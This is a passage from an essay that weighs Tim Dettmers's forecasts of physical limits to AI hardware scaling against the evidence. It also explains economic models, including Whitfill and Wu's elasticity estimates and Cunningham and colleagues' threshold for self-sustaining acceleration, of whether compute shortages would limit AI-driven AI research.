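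This is a good answer to the claim that scaling is nearly over, because developers could still train much larger models even if chips stopped improving today. Fu doesn't dispute that moving data takes a lot of resources or that each step of progress takes more than the last. A tenfold gain also doesn't prove that AGI is within reach. Fu relies partly on a lower standard, usefulness, and notes that AI already helps people write kernels.

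The two men largely agree on how useful AI is. When they appeared together on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommended AI agents and said the benefit depends on how people use them. Dettmers had just published a guide to automating one's own work, in which he admits that the email agent he built was slower than using Gmail.

### What the next year can settle

Dettmers's forecast implies that scaling will become physically infeasible between December 2026 and December 2027. As of October 2026 there is little sign of this. Chips are still getting faster, and developers are still building larger sites, including Microsoft's Fairwater campus, which won't be complete until 2028. Dettmers also expected improvements in how engineers connect chips within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027, but it is too early to judge that prediction.

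He had suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress, which looks wrong so far. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues describe the growth of AI capabilities as already rapid and cite surveys and benchmarks that suggest AI systems are increasingly useful for discovering better algorithms.

The end of 2027 may not settle the argument, though. If training runs stopped growing in 2028, the reason might be that investors refused to double their spending again, which would be a financial limit rather than a physical one. If they kept growing, Dettmers would be wrong about the date, but AGI could still need more computation than anyone can supply. Chip performance would be a better test. If the next few generations of chips did no more work per dollar in the same number format, he would be right about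 hardware, whatever happened to budgets.

### Forecasts from 2015 and about 2020

Dettmers has predicted a physical limit before, in a blog post comparing the brain with neural networks (Dettmers, 2015). He concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. He estimated the brain's computing power at about $10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

A single data centre now has roughly the arithmetic that Dettmers thought a brain needed, much sooner than his conclusion suggests. At the growth rate that Epoch AI reports, the largest AI data centre now has the equivalent of about a million H100s, which at peak speed do $10^{21}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. However, Dettmers also doubted that so many chips could work together efficiently, which would keep them below peak speed.

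Critics also questioned the estimate, which Dettmers treated as a minimum. A better design might need far less computation, as with the bricks in Carlsmith's bridge, and programmers often find shortcuts. For example, comparing a signal of a million points with every shifted copy of itself takes $10^{12}$ multiplications by the direct method. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, gets the same result in under a billion operations, so an estimate based on the direct method would be more than a thousand times too high.

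About five years later, in a forum comment posted as tim_dettmers, he listed several hard limits. Engineers can't build anything smaller than an atom, a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area, signals can't travel faster than light, and on-chip memory gets slower as it grows. He wrote that computers would reach all of these limits "within a couple of years", which would have been around 2022. He thought a further hundredfold gain in capability was realistic and that designs such as mixtures of experts would add a factor of 10 to 100.

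The date was wrong, because the H100 and Rubin both came later and were large improvements. The size of the gain is harder to check because he didn't say how he measured capability. If he meant training computation, it grew about a thousandfold in the next five years at the usual rate of 4× a year, which is more than his first figure but within the total he allowed.

Dettmers also wrote that beyond a certain cluster size, extra chips stop helping. He was right, but he greatly underestimated how far away that limit was. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph later calculated that latency sets such a limit for a three-month training run at about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, some 40,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Dettmers's new deadline is about five years later than his old one and relies on much the same reasoning. It could still turn out to be right, but it deserves more caution than a first forecast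 would.

### More researchers, the same chips

Dettmers doesn't expect AI to escape these limits by improving itself. He thinks even a superintelligence would face diminishing returns, so it would fill gaps in what AI can do without pushing the frontier much further. Economists have studied a narrower version of this argument. Even if AI systems can do all the thinking in AI research, they still need chips to test their ideas, so the supply of chips might limit how fast the research moves.

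A hypothetical laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. One experiment in 20 leads to a better algorithm, so the laboratory finds five improvements a month. It then adds a thousand AI researchers. If they only propose more ideas of the same quality, the laboratory still finds five improvements, because it can't test more ideas. If they can reject most bad ideas in advance, so that one experiment in four succeeds, it finds 25. If they can also learn as much from experiments a tenth the size, the laboratory can run 1,000 a month and find 250.

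When extra thinking can make up for missing chips, economists call the two substitutes. When it is of little use without more chips, they call them complements. A number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures where a case lies between these extremes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the total research effort $F$ that a laboratory gets from computation $K$ and labour $L$:

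$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of computation. If the two inputs have equal weight and computation stays fixed, adding labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35× | 3,200× |
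| 1 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2.00× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. With $\sigma = 0.5$, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu ask whether AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" through software alone, with algorithms improving faster and faster on the same chips. They start from the invention of an AI that can fully replace human researchers. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion is possible, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort stops growing, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

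### The same data, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek paid for staff and computation between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on changes in relative prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to computation, a laboratory that can substitute one for the other will use much more computation per employee. The baseline estimate was $\sigma = 2.58$, which means that a laboratory uses six times as much computation per employee when the relative price of labour doubles. Labour and computation are strong substitutes at that value, so chips would not limit AI researchers very much.

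However, the baseline ignores the growing size of the best models. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments near the size of the frontier model. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of computation with the number of such experiments:

$$E = x \times \frac{\text{research computation}}{\text{training computation of the frontier model}}$$

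The factor $x$ accounts for learning from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, $x$ is 1,000. When research computation and the frontier model both grow fourfold, the number of possible experiments stays the same. More efficient algorithms don't change this, because they increase what a given amount of computation can do by the same factor for research and for the frontier model.

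This time the estimate was $-0.10$. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The estimates differ because the price of computation fell, while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, laboratories spent a shrinking share of their money on staff. If a laboratory spends a larger share on computation as it gets cheaper, it is replacing labour with computation. But a laboratory that spends a larger share on experiments even as they get more expensive presumably can't do without them.

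The data can't show which of the two versions is correct. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research computation was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. But if the first version were correct, adding the size of the frontier model to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, and it changed the result completely.

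The real value of $x$ may also depend on how well AI researchers work, though Whitfill and Wu treat it as fixed. Careful design and small trial runs can replace some large experiments. If AI became much better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, past spending would be a poor guide to $x$.

Even the pessimistic estimate doesn't make computation a barrier to AGI. The intelligence explosion that Whitfill and Wu consider begins only after AI can replace human researchers, by which time AGI may already exist or be close. Before then, if computation and research labour are strong complements, AI assistants couldn't make AGI arrive much sooner unless the supply of chips also grew. That supply is growing quickly, so research would continue, but its pace would depend on hardware. By the tenfold test, computation would then be a bottleneck for AI research, even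 if better algorithms mattered most.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their colleagues ask whether AI progress would speed up even if nobody added chips or human researchers. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. But the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones may take more effort.

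It occurs if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the yearly gain in their quality by more than 1%. Suppose algorithm quality is 100 and rises by 10 points a year, or 10%. If each 1% improvement raises the yearly gain by 1.2%, the gain will be 23 points a year, or 11.5%, by the time quality reaches 200. If each 1% improvement raises it by only 0.8%, the gain at that point will be about 17 points, or 8.7%, so the growth rate is falling.

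In industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1%, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI could be different because it contributes to its own research. Cunningham and his colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has raised productivity by around 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research becomes 2.4 times as productive at 9% a point and four times as productive at 15%.

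They call this a rough calculation and say the 9% has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Being below the threshold also doesn't mean progress is slowing, because companies keep adding chips.

A shortage of computation for experiments is one of several things that could weaken the feedback. AI might lack the judgement to choose good research problems, which would leave human researchers as the bottleneck. Laboratories might also run short of data, or of chips for training or for running their AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) focuses on how far AI labour can replace human labour. It acknowledges that a lack of computation for experiments could hold back progress, but does not model this.

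AI companies could answer some of these questions. Cunningham and his colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. The spending figures would replace the ratio of one to three that Whitfill and Wu had to assume for every laboratory.
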